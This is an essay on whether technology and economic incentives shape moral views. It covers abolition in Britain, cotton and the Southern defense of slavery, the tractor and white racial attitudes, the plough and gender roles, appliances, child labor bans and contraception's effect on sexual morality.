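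Antislavery opinion was common in Britain long before anybody organized a campaign. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American war was a large part of what led people to act on it. When the colonists complained that Parliament was trying to enslave them, their critics in Britain pointed to the Africans the colonists themselves owned. The colonists answered that British merchants had brought those Africans over. Each side began to treat slavery as evidence of the other's bad character. After Britain lost the war, some Britons wanted to show that their country still deserved an empire, and campaigning against the slave trade was a way to do so. Brown calls the standing that people gain in this way moral capital. Independence also took the mainland slaveholders out of the empire, which left the West Indian planters with fewer allies. So people's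 options did change before 1787, because condemning slavery now helped their reputations, but the change came from the war and had little to do with industry.

Religious conviction against slavery predated the war. In 1758, Quakers in Philadelphia began to discipline members who bought slaves, and nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers. Evangelical Anglicans also believed that God punishes nations for their sins, so they saw the slave trade as everyone's concern. But Christianity alone can't explain the change, because Christians had tolerated slavery for centuries, and a missionary society of the Church of England owned a sugar plantation in Barbados.

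Enslaved people opposed slavery throughout. In 1791 they rose in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and after thirteen years of war they had created Haiti, where slavery was illegal. In the British colonies, the leaders of revolts in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 tried to limit violence and to negotiate, and Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, credits them with strengthening British abolitionism and speeding up emancipation. The revolts also made slavery more expensive, because Britain had to pay for troops and planters lost crops and buildings. Studying only British voters' beliefs would miss this pressure.

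### Whether abolition had to happen

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on Brown to argue that abolition might never have happened. He thinks a world with modern technology and widespread legal slavery was a real possibility. Most large societies had kept slaves for thousands of years, and few people in them had called for a complete end to it. Slavery was still profitable when Britain turned against it. To end it, Parliament paid slaveholders £20 million, or about £25 for each person freed, and it spent some £12 million more over half a century on suppressing other countries' slave trading. The movement grew from a small network in which campaigners such as Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who publicly shamed the slaveholders in his own church, had an outsized influence. Other countries gave up the trade partly because Britain bribed or coerced them.

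Critics can object that other governments acted against slavery at around the same time as Britain. Vermont banned slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794. So many decisions in so few years suggest a common cause that didn't depend on any particular group of campaigners. MacAskill's defenders can answer that the decisions were not independent, since reformers in different countries read each other's work and wrote to one another. The French case also shows how easily a society could go back, since Napoleon restored slavery in 1802.

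A second objection is that Brown's history makes it plausible that no British campaign would have started in the 1780s without the American war, but does not show that none would have started by 1900. Richer and more literate societies might have come to reject slavery later, for reasons that were weaker in 1787. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in industrial economies, so industry and literacy do not guarantee that a society will reject forced labour. Resistance by enslaved people makes the survival of slavery less likely than an account of Quakers and members of Parliament would suggest, although Haiti is the only country where a revolt by enslaved people ended slavery outright.

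It is therefore easier to accept that the date of abolition and Britain's leading part in it were contingent than that the eventual outcome was. We have only one history, so nobody can estimate the probability that slavery would have lasted. Either way, MacAskill's argument counts against the idea that industrial options alone would have persuaded people to oppose slavery.

### Cotton and the "positive good"

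The short-fibered cotton that grows well in the inland South has seeds that cling to the fiber, and a worker needed about a day to clean a pound by hand. With Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, one person could clean fifty pounds a day. American cotton output rose from about 3,000 bales in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, and the enslaved population rose from 700,000 to almost four million.

Far Outliers' *Effects of Cotton Gin and Indian Removal on Slavery* (2023), an extract from the historian David Williams's book *Bitterly Divided*, describes how Southern opinion changed. Around 1800 most Americans regarded slavery as an economic dead end that would eventually disappear, and leading Southerners commonly called it a necessary evil. In 1820 Thomas Jefferson, who owned hundreds of people over his lifetime, compared slavery to holding a wolf by the ear, because he thought keeping it was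 unjust and ending it was unsafe. In 1836 James Henry Hammond, a cotton planter from South Carolina, told the House that slavery was the greatest blessing Providence had given the South. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun, from the same state, told Congress it was "a positive good."

Benjamin Harvey Hill, a Georgia planter and politician, said that Washington and Jefferson had felt opposed to slavery because they "never studied the argument of the cotton gin," and that Southerners now saw slavery's justice and "its providence too." David Williams reads this as a candid admission of self-interest. It may also show how self-interest became sincere belief. A believer who thinks God governs the world can take the wealth slavery brings to a country as a sign that God approves of it.

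Grynaviski and Munger (2017), in *Reconstructing Racism*, explain the change by slaveholders' need to protect their property in human beings and their wish to think of themselves as good people. Racism served both purposes, in two inconsistent versions. In one, Africans were like children who could not look after themselves, so owning them was a form of fatherly care. In the other, they were like cattle, so an owner owed them only upkeep, and it was easier to sell a woman away from her family. Slaveholders used both versions, which suggests they wanted a justification more than a consistent theory of human nature.

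As cotton spread, slaveholders had more to gain from these beliefs. According to Econlib, owning slaves returned an average of 8 to 10 percent a year, about what other investments earned, because buyers bid up the price of slaves whenever their labor became more profitable. By the mid-1850s a young field hand sold for more than $1,200. An owner of twenty would lose about $24,000 to emancipation, even if he earned no more each year than a man with railroad shares. His position resembles that of the meat eater in Hestermann and colleagues' model, who loses more from admitting a harm the more meat she expects to eat.

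Slaveholders also used the law to take away alternatives. By the Civil War, seven slave states had banned owners from freeing anyone without the legislature's approval. According to Econlib, one reason was that a large free Black community would have helped enslaved people escape or resist. The bans meant that an owner with doubts about slavery could do less about them, which gave him another reason to put them aside. If slaveholders had really believed that Black people could not manage on their own, they would have had less reason to fear a prosperous free community.

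### Dates, regions and earlier defenses

The dates fit the economic explanation only loosely. In 1821, after almost three decades of growth in cotton, a leading Georgia newspaper wrote that no editor in the region dared to defend slavery as a principle. In 1827, 106 of the country's 130 abolition societies were in the South. After Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in August 1831, the state's legislature debated a plan to send slaves born there after 1840 to Africa. The governor and much of the press supported it. The plan failed, and according to Grynaviski and Munger, critics of slavery had largely vanished from Southern politics within five years. A supporter of the economic explanation could call this delay a cultural lag in Ogburn's sense, but they could say the same about almost any dates.

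Several other things happened around 1830. The federal and state governments drove the Creeks, Choctaws, Chickasaws and Cherokees from their land, which gave cotton planters room to expand. David Williams thinks this completed the change in slaveholders' views. Northern abolitionists began to demand immediate emancipation and in 1835 mailed antislavery pamphlets to the South. Turner's followers had killed more than fifty white people. Planters who had called slavery an evil when nobody threatened it may have begun to praise it because they were now under attack. If so, some of the change was in what they were willing to say in public. Dissent also became dangerous. James Birney, a former Alabama slaveholder, had to move to Ohio to publish his antislavery newspaper.

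Regional differences support the economic explanation more clearly. Most of the Southern abolition societies of 1827 were in North Carolina and Tennessee, and almost none were in the cotton states further south. In Delaware and Maryland, where little cotton grew, owners freed people in large numbers after the Revolution. By 1860, 90 percent of Delaware's Black population and half of Maryland's were free, partly because owners feared that their slaves would run away to the nearby free states. Virginia also grew little cotton, but high cotton prices further south still gave Virginians a reason to keep slavery. The Virginia professor Thomas Dew, who published one of the most influential defenses of slavery in 1832, described his state as one that raised slaves for sale to others.

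The arguments for slavery were older than the cotton gin, and some went back to Aristotle. In Boston in 1701, John Saffin, a merchant and judge, published a defense of slavery that relied on the Bible. More than a thousand Virginians signed petitions against emancipation in 1784 and 1785, some of them citing Scripture. In 1790, congressmen from South Carolina and Georgia, where planters already used slaves to grow rice, defended slavery in response to a Quaker petition. During the cotton boom, more people in public life professed this existing morality and fewer contradicted it. Historians can't measure the shift in private opinion, because the surviving speeches, sermons and newspapers come mostly from slaveholders and people who depended on them, and only about a quarter of Southern white families owned slaves in 1860.

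### Comparing Britain and the South

The evidence from both countries counts against the claim that options determine moral views. Britain attacked slavery while it was still profitable. In the American South, the cotton gin gave both free farmers and slaveholders a new crop. Wright argues that early growers used slaves on cotton because they already owned them and were looking for a crop to replace tobacco and indigo. The gin's effect therefore depended on slavery and on ideas about race that already existed.

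A defender could improve the strong claim by applying it to the options of particular groups instead of whole countries, but it would then predict too much opposition to slavery in some places. This version fits the planters in Jamaica and Mississippi, who had a fortune to lose and defended slavery, and the mill workers in Manchester, who owned no slaves and signed petitions against it. Most people in the Netherlands also owned no slaves, yet the Dutch antislavery movement stayed small and the country kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Wright (2022) points out in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy* that many businesses in the American North dealt routinely with slaveholders, and that some promoted activities that supported slavery.

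The more modest claim, that options make some views easier to hold and act on, explains who resisted abolition better than who led it. Distance made it easy for British people to condemn slavery, and the rising price of slaves made it hard for Southerners. The difference showed in the responses to two revolts a few months apart. The Jamaican revolt of 1831 pushed Britain toward emancipation, while Virginia's debate after Turner's revolt left slavery intact and its defenders more confident. But the claim also predicts that those who profited from slavery would change their minds most. In Britain, condemnation instead spread among people who had never had much to give up, and the planters had to be compensated.

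When free labor disappointed after 1838, British people's condemnation of slavery held up better than their conduct. Sugar production in Jamaica fell, and free labor had turned out to be no cheaper than slave labor there. Britain did not bring slavery back, and few people in Britain proposed it. But from 1846 Parliament phased out the extra duty on foreign sugar, and British families bought more sugar grown by enslaved people in Cuba and Brazil.

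Selection among existing views fits this history best. Quakers had condemned slavery, and others had defended it from Scripture, before either the American war or the cotton gin. Those events changed what people gained by taking each side, and the position that became more rewarding spread. But we can't tell from the petitions and newspapers how many people changed their minds and how many only spoke up or fell silent. Selection also doesn't explain why the Quakers opposed slavery so early. And the process didn't reverse when the original interest was removed. Grynaviski and Munger stress that the racism slaveholders developed to justify slavery outlived it by generations, and was still there when the tractor changed what white Southerners needed from Black workers.

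## Labor-saving machines and views of race, women and children

After 1865, landowners in the cotton South had to pay the people they had once owned, and for decades they had no machine that could do the same work. So they gained from norms that kept Black workers poor, afraid and unable to leave. A machine that takes over such work reduces this gain, so people have less reason to enforce the norms, defend them or teach them to their children.

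Machines do not always weaken norms of this kind. The cotton gin made enslaved labor more valuable, and the plough seems to have strengthened the belief that women belong at home. A machine may also free people for other work. For example, a washing machine can give a wife time for a paid job. It is easier to find out how a machine changed people's work than how it changed their moral views, and much of the research measures only the work.

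### Slavery and white attitudes today

*The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) compared the attitudes of white people in different Southern counties. It combined the enslaved share of each county's population in the 1860 census, the last before abolition, with surveys of more than 40,000 white Southerners between 2006 and 2011. The surveys recorded whether people identified as Democrats and whether they supported affirmative action. They also measured racial resentment, for example by asking whether Black Americans should overcome prejudice and work their way up as Irish, Italian and Jewish Americans did. An older survey, from 1984 to 1998, asked people to rate how warmly they felt toward white and Black people on a scale from 0 to 100.

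In counties where the enslaved share of the population was 20 percentage points higher, the share of whites who now identify as Democrats is 2.3 points lower, and the share who support affirmative action is 3 points lower. Whites' racial resentment is 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale, and their extra warmth toward their own race is 7 points greater. These estimates adjust for differences between states and for each county's population, farms, transport and terrain. The first three differences are small, at around a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference in warmth is about a third of a standard deviation, but it is based on only 50 counties.

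Counties with many slaves may have been unusual in ways the census did not record. The researchers therefore used data on the land, as the plough study did. They predicted each county's enslaved share from how well its soil and climate suited cotton, then related this prediction to present attitudes. Economists call cotton suitability, used in this way, an instrumental variable. This method gave larger differences. A 20-point higher enslaved share went with a share of Democrats about 5.5 points lower and support for affirmative action about 5 points lower.

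The method works only if cotton land affects today's attitudes only through slavery. Good cotton land might also have kept a county rural, for example, and rural voters tend to be more conservative. Outside the South, cotton suitability had almost no relation to attitudes, or the opposite relation to the one found in the South. This counts against such other explanations, but the comparison is rough because few Northern farmers ever grew cotton.

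The number of Black people living near whites today seems to explain little of the relation between slavery and whites' attitudes. The counties with the most slaves in 1860 still tend to have the largest Black populations, but the relation hardly changed when Acharya and colleagues adjusted for this. They also found little sign that migration had sorted people by their views. Whites who moved into or out of the old slave counties between 1935 and 1940 had much the same characteristics as whites who moved elsewhere, though five years is a small part of the time since emancipation.

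### What the tractor changed

According to Acharya and colleagues, emancipation gave whites in these counties two reasons to keep Black people down. Black men could now vote, and in some places Black residents outnumbered whites nine to one. Black workers could also demand wages or leave. Planters used terror, vagrancy laws and convict labor to keep labor costs low. Each additional 10 percentage points in the share of a county's population enslaved in 1860 was associated with nearly two more lynchings of Black people per 100,000 residents between 1882 and 1930. Poor whites joined in the violence, even though low wages for Black workers may have pulled down their own. People who took part may have come to think worse of their victims to feel better about themselves, much as meat eaters persuade themselves that farm animals suffer little.

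If this is right, the influence of slavery should have faded sooner where landowners stopped needing Black field hands sooner. Tractors began to replace mules and workers on cotton farms in the 1930s, and farmers in some counties bought them much faster than farmers in others. In counties where the number of tractors did not grow between 1930 and 1940, a 10-point higher share of enslaved people in the past goes with a 1.8-point lower share of Democrats among white people today. Where the number grew rapidly, the same 10-point difference goes with a share only 0.2 points lower, and the margin of error includes zero.

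The published figures appear to contain two errors. The article defines rapid growth as 0.06 more tractors per 100,000 acres, which is very unlikely to be right because it would mean less than one extra tractor in a typical county. The coefficients in its table also imply a difference of about 0.45 points in the rapidly mechanizing counties, not the reported 0.2. Neither error would change the main result, because "rapid" refers to the 90th percentile of counties whatever the unit, and the difference still falls by three-quarters, from 1.8 points to 0.45.

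Party identity is an imperfect measure of racial views because people also choose a party for other reasons, such as taxes, religion and abortion. The parties' positions on race have also changed. Until the mid-twentieth century the Democrats were the party of white supremacy in the South, so a white voter in 1900 and his great-grandson in 2010 could hold similar racial views but support opposite parties. Acharya and colleagues accept this and argue that parents passed down racial attitudes rather than party loyalty.

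The other measures capture racial attitudes more directly, but still imperfectly. The question on affirmative action also mentioned women, and someone may oppose such programs because she dislikes government preferences of any kind. Still, the tractor result holds for these measures as well as for party. By the same coefficients, the relation between slavery and opposition to affirmative action is about 60 percent weaker in the rapidly mechanizing counties, and its relation to racial resentment is about two-thirds weaker.

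The coefficients link faster tractor growth to less resentment only in counties where slaves had made up more than about 30 percent of the population. In counties with little slavery, they link it to more resentment and less support for affirmative action. The incentive theory predicts that attitudes would soften where planters had depended on Black labor, but it does not explain why they would be harsher elsewhere. Tractor growth was therefore probably related to something else about these counties as well.

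Tractors weren't assigned to counties at random, so more tolerant counties might have mechanized first. But Acharya and colleagues found no relation between tractor growth and either racial violence or the wage gap between Black and white workers. Many early adopters were counties hit by the Mississippi floods of 1927, which had nothing to do with local opinion. Tractors also drove Black farm workers away, so whites' racial attitudes might have softened because they had fewer Black neighbors. Yet in counties that lost more of their Black population, the relation between slavery and attitudes was, if anything, stronger. The largest remaining gap in the evidence is that the surveys date from about 70 years after the tractors arrived, and there are no comparable surveys of whites in these counties from 1930.

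### When the counties diverged

Acharya and colleagues think that whites in high-slavery and low-slavery counties held similar racial views until the Civil War and diverged after emancipation. They cite the 1851 elections for governor in Georgia and Mississippi, in which moderates ran against defenders of states' rights who talked openly of secession. The moderates did at least as well in counties with more slaves as in those with fewer.

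The political scientists Bateman and Schickler dispute this in *Deeper Roots* (2023). They argue that the candidates of 1851 mostly stood for the old Democratic and Whig parties under new names, so people voted much as they always had. Among voters who broke with their party, the shift toward the moderates was greatest where slavery was rare. In South Carolina, which had never had two parties, districts with more slaves clearly preferred the radicals.

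Bateman and Schickler also examined how state legislators voted on the rights of free Black people before the war, and summarized the results in a Broadstreet blog post, also titled *Deeper Roots*. In Virginia, for example, legislators from districts with more slaves were more likely to vote against letting free Black people learn to read. They were also more likely to oppose requiring the state to get free Black residents' consent before removing them. The pattern in North Carolina and Tennessee was similar. These votes are indirect evidence of what constituents believed, but they concerned Black people's rights much more directly than an election for governor did.

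The critics object that cotton land can't show when or how slavery influenced later attitudes, though they have not questioned its use to show that slavery did influence them. If the counties already differed in 1830, the cause might have been daily life in a slave society, or more prejudiced people choosing to own slaves, and not only the struggle over labor after 1865. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2023) replied in *Slavery, Politics, and Causality* that attitudes from before the Civil War cannot easily explain the pattern, and that conditions after the war gave whites of every class an incentive to adopt anti-Black views.

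Both could be partly right, since an old difference may have widened after the war. Presidential election results seem to show a widening, but they include Black voters as well as white ones. Counties with more slavery voted much more heavily Democratic than others after Reconstruction, and the gap peaked around the time the Southern states finished taking the vote away from Black men. Once Black Republicans could no longer vote, the Democratic share in those counties would have risen even if no white person had changed his mind.

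The tractor test does not depend on which came first. Planters had reasons to justify forced labor before 1865 and cheap labor afterward, and the tractor weakened their reasons to justify cheap labor. Bateman and Schickler themselves agree that racism was strongest where whites had the greatest need to justify coercion.

### The plough and women's work

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup argued that the plough shaped gender norms by making farm work more of a man's job. Ploughing took strength and reduced the need for weeding, which women and children usually did. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested whether women did less of the farm work in societies with the plough, using anthropologists' records of 660 societies. On a scale from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women do), societies with the plough scored 0.88 points lower than those without it. In a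 smaller sample with more detailed records, women in plough societies did a smaller share of every farm task, from clearing land to harvesting.

Alesina and colleagues linked these records to the present by matching 7,612 living languages to the societies whose descendants speak them. They then estimated what share of each country's people had ancestors who used the plough. In countries where this share was 47 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, women's labor force participation in 2000 was 5.85 percentage points lower, after adjusting for income and other factors. Women's participation ranged from 16 percent in Pakistan to 90 percent in Burundi. Almost all of Europe used the plough, so plough use cannot explain why attitudes differ within Western Europe.

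The economists compared peoples whose land suited different crops. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing because farmers must prepare a large area quickly. Sorghum and millet benefit much less, although people use them for similar foods and they yield about as much. Peoples whose land suited wheat, barley and rye were more likely to adopt the plough, and their descendants have less equal gender roles today.

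A country where people once ploughed may also have laws or industries that keep women at home. To separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of laws and industries, Alesina and colleagues studied people born and raised in the United States or Europe whose parents had immigrated. A woman whose parents came from Ethiopia, where farmers used the plough, faces the same laws and employers as a neighbor whose parents came from Rwanda, where they did not. Those whose parents came from plough cultures were less supportive of equality between men and women, and the women were less likely to work.

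This is good evidence that families carry beliefs about women from one country to another, but weaker evidence that the plough produced those beliefs, because Ethiopian and Rwandan parents differ in many ways besides their ancestors' tools. *Modern Gender Roles and Agricultural History* (Casper Worm Hansen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard, 2015) found less equal gender roles in societies that had farmed for longer, even after adjusting for the plough. One reason it gives is that cereals need a lot of processing, which kept women indoors.

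Neighboring places resemble each other in many ways, so a hundred countries provide less evidence than a hundred independent cases would. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly took well-known studies of history's long-run effects and replaced the historical cause with random numbers that were similar in nearby places. The random numbers often fitted the modern data just as well. The plough study could have the same problem, because whole regions either had the plough or lacked it. Alesina and colleagues found the same relation among people living in the same district, which partly answers this objection.

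### Appliances, jobs and approval

Household appliances reached many homes within living memory, so there are better records of what happened before and after. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) asks whether appliances could explain why so many married women took jobs in the twentieth century. In its mathematical model, each household decides whether to buy the new appliances and whether the wife should work. Appliances do part of the housework, so a wife who has them gives up less at home by taking a job. The paper concludes that the model can help explain the rise in married women's employment. The model shows what effect appliances could have had, and other researchers have tried to measure the actual effect.

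*Increase in number of working women due to appliance ownership* (Notre Dame News) reports that between 1960 and 1970 the share of married American women who worked rose from 33 to 43 percent, while the share of households with washers, dryers and freezers rose from 11 to 28 percent. Jobs may also have led to appliance purchases, since a wife who works has more money for a washing machine and more need of one. To address this, *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation* uses the share of single women in the same state who owned each appliance, which a married woman's job could not have caused. Something else about the state, such as a growing acceptance of women who lived independently, could still have affected both single women's appliance ownership and married women's employment.

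*Assessing the "Engines of Liberation"* (Cavalcanti and Tavares, 2008) compared countries and found that more women worked where appliances were cheaper. Other economists think changing norms and new kinds of jobs did more than appliances to bring women into paid work (Ideas for India, *Fruits of liberation*). Each explanation would produce a rise in both women's employment and appliance ownership, so these two trends alone cannot show which mattered more.

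These studies are about jobs, and none of them shows that women who bought washing machines, or their husbands, came to think better of working wives. But American opinion did change. In 1936 fewer than one in five people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, and by 1998 fewer than one in five disapproved. The economist Raquel Fernández, who cites these polls in *Cultural Change as a Learning Process* (2013), attributes the change to women learning from each other. At first few wives worked, so nobody knew much about how it would affect a family in the long run. As more wives took jobs, other women could see the effects, and more followed.

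Appliances could have started or sped up this process by making it easier for the first wives to take jobs. They would then have changed attitudes indirectly, through the example of women who worked. To test this, researchers would need to check whether approval rose sooner in towns that got electricity and washing machines sooner, and whether it rose among people who owned no appliances but knew women who had them.

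Appliances may also have made people expect more of housewives. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that standards of cleanliness rose as the equipment improved, and that housewives took over work that servants and commercial laundries had done. When laundry took a whole day, a mother had an excuse for sending her son to school in yesterday's shirt. Once she had a washing machine, the neighbors might think she was neglecting him, so she spent some of the time she saved on meeting the new standard.

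### Who wants to ban child labor

The economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti, in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (2005), explain how a change in technology could lead working people to support a ban on child labor. In their model, unskilled adults compete with children for work. A ban makes labor scarcer and raises the adults' wages, but parents lose whatever their own children were earning. In simplified form, a worker gains from a ban if

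g > nc

where g is the rise in his own wage, n is the number of his children who work and c is what each of them earns. Suppose a ban would raise a father's pay by two shillings a week and each working child brings home one and a half. With one child at work he gains half a shilling from the ban, but with four he loses four shillings.

Parents decide how many children to have long before they know how a vote on banning child labor will go, and they can't reverse the decision. Those who expect their children to work have large families and then depend on the children's wages. Those who expect to send their children to school have fewer, because schooling is expensive, and would lose nothing from a ban. The same economy can therefore settle into a lasting state where families are large, children work and most workers oppose a ban, or one where families are small, children go to school and most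 workers support it.

New technology can move a society from large families that rely on child labor to small families that educate their children and support a ban on child labor. If machines raise the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, schooling becomes a better investment, and young couples start to have fewer children and educate them. As these couples replace the older generation, support for a ban grows. Doepke and Zilibotti think this fits nineteenth-century Britain, where wage inequality rose before the main restrictions on child labor, and fertility then fell as schooling spread.

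The model explains political support rather than moral belief. A father could vote for a ban only to get rid of competition, or he could come to believe that children belong in school, especially once his own are there and the belief no longer reduces his income. The model does not distinguish between the two. It also fits the early laws less well than the later ones, since most factory workers could not vote when Parliament restricted children's work in textile mills in 1833. Workers could petition and strike, but the MPs who passed the act had other motives, including religious ones.

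### Why attitudes outlast the incentive

People sometimes still have an incentive to hold an attitude after its original cause has gone. Alesina and colleagues point out that a society that believes women belong at home may write this belief into its property laws, or build up industries that need physical strength. Both make work outside the home less rewarding for women, so the belief continues to suit people's circumstances after they stop using ploughs. Similarly, in the child-labor model, a ban leads people to have small families, and parents with small families have no reason to repeal it, even if the technology that first led them to support the ban has disappeared.

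The beliefs of immigrants' children are harder to explain this way, because the children live away from the old laws and industries. Alesina and colleagues think of such beliefs as rules of thumb. A person can't work out from scratch what to do in every situation, so she relies on general rules about what is right, most of which she learned as a child. These rules save effort because she doesn't keep checking them, but this also means she may not notice when the conditions behind them have changed.

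Parents are an obvious source of these rules. Acharya and colleagues used a 1965 survey of high school seniors and their parents, which followed the students until 1997. Among the 241 students who lived in the South at the start, those whose parents strongly preferred whites to Blacks tended to share that preference, and still did at about age 50. They had usually grown up in the same town as their parents, so schools, churches and neighbors may account for some of the resemblance. The relation between slavery and attitudes was also about as strong among whites born after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 as among older whites. The younger group had never lived under legal segregation as adults or profited from cheap Black labor in the cotton fields.

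Parents passing on their attitudes would probably not be enough to preserve a difference for as long as the county data suggest. Suppose each generation passes on 70 percent of the gap in attitudes between two counties and nothing else maintains it. After five generations, or about 150 years, only 17 percent would be left. Segregation laws and the demand for cheap labor renewed the actual gap for much of that time, which may be why it is still visible. Ploughing likewise continued for centuries in many places, so the norm it favored had support for part of that time.

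Neighbors with the same options can inherit different attitudes depending on where their grandparents lived, which is evidence against the claim that people's present options determine their moral views. Past options could explain the difference, but that explanation, like cultural lag, would fit almost any result. The tractor study avoids this problem better than the other studies because it tests a prediction about where attitudes should change sooner.

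## Contraception and sexual morality

Pollsters were already asking Americans about premarital sex when single women began to use the contraceptive pill, whereas there are no comparable surveys of white Southerners from before the tractor. In 1968, 15 percent of American women had a permissive view of premarital sex, although about 40 percent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex. In 1983, the figures were 45 percent and 73 percent. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) concludes from this data that practice changed before approval did, and attributes both changes to better contraception.

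They count a woman as permissive if she said premarital sex was not wrong, or wrong only sometimes. The size of the lag depends on the poll. The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans the same question for decades, began in 1972, so the 1968 figure comes from an earlier poll. Downey's *Sexual morality* reports that about 47 percent of the survey's respondents in 1972 said premarital sex was always or almost always wrong, so about half were permissive. That figure includes men, but permissive views can hardly have spread from 15 percent of women to half of all adults in four years, so the two polls probably differed in wording or sample.

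A stricter measure of approval also shows a gap between attitudes and behavior. Twenge, Sherman and Wells (2015) report that the share of Americans who thought premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s to 49 percent in the 2000s and 58 percent in 2010–12. *Trends in premarital sex in the United States, 1954-2003* (2007) reports that, in a 2002 survey, 75 percent of people had had premarital sex by age 20.

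### The daughter's choice

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues explain the change with a mathematical model of families. Parents first decide how much shame to instill in a daughter. Later she decides whether to have sex before marriage. In simplified form, she does so if

J > p(S + L)

Here J is the pleasure she expects and p is the chance that she will become pregnant as a teenager. S is the shame she would feel about having a child outside marriage, which is weaker if many of her friends are having sex too. L is everything else she would lose by having the child, such as schooling, earnings or a richer husband.

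The researchers put p at 45 percent in 1900 and 20 percent in 2000. Suppose S is 10 and L is 20. In 1900 the expected harm from sex is 0.45 × 30, or 13.5, so a young woman for whom J is 10 abstains. In 2000 the expected harm is 0.2 × 30, or 6, so the same woman has sex, although she would be just as ashamed of a pregnancy. If parents then instilled less shame, so that S was 4, the expected harm would fall to 4.8, and even a woman for whom J is 5 would have sex.

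In this model, a woman feels shame only if she has a child. Many people, however, have thought premarital sex is wrong even if nobody gets pregnant, because God forbids it or because sex belongs in marriage. Better contraception gives them no reason to change their minds.

The pill accounts for only part of the fall in p. The share of American teenagers who used any contraception rose from 40 percent in 1900 to 80 percent in 2002, when about half of girls used a condom the first time they had sex. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think the pill made very little difference to teenagers because few of them used it. But Goldin and Katz (2002) report in *The Power of the Pill* that by 1976, 73 percent of single women aged 18 and 19 who had ever used contraception had taken the pill. Both could be right, since the first estimate is based on what girls used the first time they had sex and the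 second on what they had ever used.

### The parents' choice

Socialization takes time and effort, so parents in the model instill shame only as long as it is worth the trouble. They ignore their daughter's pleasure but care about how well she will live as an adult. To them, one more unit of shame is worth

p² × n × D

where D is what the parents would lose if she had a child outside marriage, and n measures how many daughters are close to the point of decision. The chance of pregnancy, p, comes in twice. A daughter who is unlikely to get pregnant has less reason to fear the shame, and if it does deter her, she probably would not have become pregnant anyway.

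In an example with 100 families, each one-unit rise in expected shame deters ten daughters from having sex. Daughters face the shame only if they become pregnant. In 1900 the chance of pregnancy is 45%, so an extra unit of shame deters 4.5 daughters, about two of whom would have become pregnant. In 2000 the chance is 20%, so an extra unit deters two daughters and prevents 0.4 pregnancies. The chance of pregnancy has fallen by a little more than half, but the same effort by parents now prevents only a fifth as many pregnancies.

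But when sex becomes less risky, more girls may be close to choosing it, which raises n and gives parents a reason to instill more shame. In an earlier draft, Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2008) worked out that, under some simplifying assumptions, shame still falls if n rises by less than 2 percent for every 1 percent fall in p. In the published simulation, the two effects cancel out until the 1980s, and then parents' efforts drop steeply.

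The model also predicts that parents instill more shame in girls who could go to college and marry a well-paid man, because these girls have more to lose from an early pregnancy. This fits American survey data in which 68 percent of girls from the richest quarter of families said a pregnancy would make them very upset, compared with 46 percent from the poorest quarter. General moral views seem to have followed a different pattern. *Cohort Changes in the Social Distribution of Tolerant Sexual Attitudes* (2016) finds support for the theory that people of higher status accepted premarital sex first and others followed. Well-off parents may have accepted premarital sex in general while still warning their own daughters about pregnancy, but the model does not separate these two attitudes.

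Churches and governments also had a financial reason to condemn premarital sex, because they often had to support the resulting children. An English statute of 1610 sent a woman to a house of correction for a year if her illegitimate child might become a cost to the parish. In eighteenth-century Ireland, churchwardens hired women known as lifters to collect abandoned babies in secret and leave them in another parish. One of these women moved 27 babies in a year, and seven died in her care.

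Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues therefore add a church to their model. The church makes parents feel disgraced if their daughter has a child outside marriage, and it does this less as contraception improves. They point out that the law became more lenient toward births outside marriage around the time contraception improved. In 1968 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped illegitimate children from suing over a parent's death, and several European countries gave these children more equal rights from 1969 onward. But courts and legislators had other reasons too, such as the unfairness of punishing children for what their parents did.

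### Where the lag comes from

The simulation derives moral approval from behavior. It assumes that the share of a generation that approves of premarital sex equals the share that had it when young. Society's approval is the average over the three generations alive at the time.

Suppose that 10 percent of the oldest generation had premarital sex, 30 percent of the middle one and 50 percent of the youngest. Overall approval is then 30 percent, 20 points below practice among the young. When the oldest generation dies and a new one arrives in which 70 percent have premarital sex, approval rises to 50 percent. It is still 20 points below practice among the young, because the older generations are still alive and haven't changed their minds. This is a precise version of Ogburn's cultural lag, but the lag follows from the assumption. Any steady rise in practice would produce it, whether or not contraception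 caused the rise.

Younger women also seem to have replaced older ones too slowly to explain the survey figures. Suppose that a third of women in 1983 had grown up since 1968, that 73 percent of these younger women approved of premarital sex, and that approval among older women was still 15 percent. Overall approval would then have been about 34 percent, not 45 percent. So either many older women changed their minds or the two polls were not comparable.

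The model's timing is also a problem. In the simulation, parents' effort to instill shame stays about the same until the 1980s, but by then the rise in approval was well under way. Downey finds that disapproval fell most steeply between people born in 1900 and those born in 1950, who grew up before the model's change in parenting. Disapproval then leveled off and fell again among people born in the 1980s, and only this last fall fits the model's timing.

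The model reproduces the rise in premarital sex but overstates how common it was in 1900. The simulated share of young women who have premarital sex rises from 26 percent in 1900 to 64 percent in 2000, while the actual share in 1900 was about 6 percent. Adding the church to the model lowers the simulated 1900 figure to 17 percent.

When the simulation was run with parents who never relaxed their efforts, 53 percent of young women had premarital sex by the end. So even in the model, most of the increase came directly from the lower risk of pregnancy, and the decline in shame added only 11 percentage points.

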